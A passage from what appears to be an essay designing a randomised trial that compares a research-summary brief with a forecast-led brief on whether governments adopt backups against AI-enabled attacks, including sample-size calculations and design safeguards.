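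The organisers would first recruit governments willing to attend a short online briefing, then randomly put each one in one of three groups.

- The first group would get a two-page summary of published research on AI-enabled attacks and on backups.
- The second would get two pages based on the same research, with the probability of an attack in the next year, the expected loss with and without backups, three options with their costs, and a recommendation.
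- The third would get nothing until the trial ended.

The same person should write and present both documents, or the trial might only measure who is the better speaker. Everyone in a government should be in the same group, so that colleagues don't pass each other the other group's document. After six months, interviewers would ask each government for the log of its last successful backup test, which is harder to exaggerate than an answer over the telephone. The interviewers wouldn't know which group each government was in.

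The size of the trial depends mainly on the difference it needs to detect. If *p* is the share that adopts backups after the review summary and *q* the share after the forecast-led brief, the number of governments needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

The 7.85 comes from the same 80% power and 5% significance level used in the earlier calculation for the hospital programme. The table assumes that a quarter of governments would adopt backups after reading the review summary.

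| Adoption after review summary | Adoption after forecast-led brief | Governments per group | Total in three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | About 330 | About 1,000 |
| 25% | 30% | About 1,250 | About 3,750 |
| 25% | 27% | About 7,550 | About 22,600 |

A ten-point difference is a reasonable target, because a smaller one might not justify the extra cost of the forecasts. Hjort and colleagues couldn't reach about a fifth of the municipalities at the end of their trial. Allowing for the same loss here raises the total to about 1,230, or 22% of the available governments. Recruiting that many is ambitious, and an association that cities already trust would probably have to do it, as the confederation did in Brazil.

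Emailing the documents would be easier but would require a much larger trial. In Brazil, 38% of invited mayors attended. If the same share of governments read the documents, a ten-point difference among readers would shrink to about four points across all the governments emailed. The trial would then need around 6,000 governments, more than exist.

A trial of 1,230 would also be too small to settle whether the review summary works better than no brief. If 20% of governments adopted backups with no brief and 25% did so after the review summary, detecting that difference would take about 1,100 governments per group. The organisers should therefore state in advance that the main comparison is between the two documents, and avoid treating an unclear result for the review as proof that reviews have no effect.

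Higher adoption isn't always better, because some governments will already have good backups and would waste money buying more. Before the trial, independent engineers could judge which governments need the measure. The better document would raise adoption among those governments without raising it among the rest. The organisers could also test a forecast-led brief with both good and poor forecasts, borrowing from an experiment described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases*, in which policymakers saw either strong or weak evidence about policies such as rent control. If the brief were just as persuasive with poor forecasts, that would be a reason for caution about the format.

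If the forecast-led brief did better, nobody would know whether the forecasts or the options had made the difference. A fourth group could receive the options and costs without probabilities. This would require another 410 governments, but it would test whether the forecasts themselves help. That is the most distinctive part of Newport's argument, since many people who dislike forecasts still favour short documents with clear options.

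Local backups are also a poor model for an emergency in a national capital. A smaller experiment could imitate the time pressure. Civil servants would have 15 minutes to read one of the two documents and would then draft a recommendation. Experienced advisers would mark the recommendations without knowing which document each writer had read. The experiment would need about 100 people per group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the marks, which is a moderate effect. Because the recommendations would have no consequences, the experiment would show which document helps people write better advice, but not which one changes policy.

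The forecasts and entries from the Swift Centre competition already provide some of the material. Someone would need to update the forecasts and commission a good literature review on each subject, preferably from a researcher who expects the reviews to do better.
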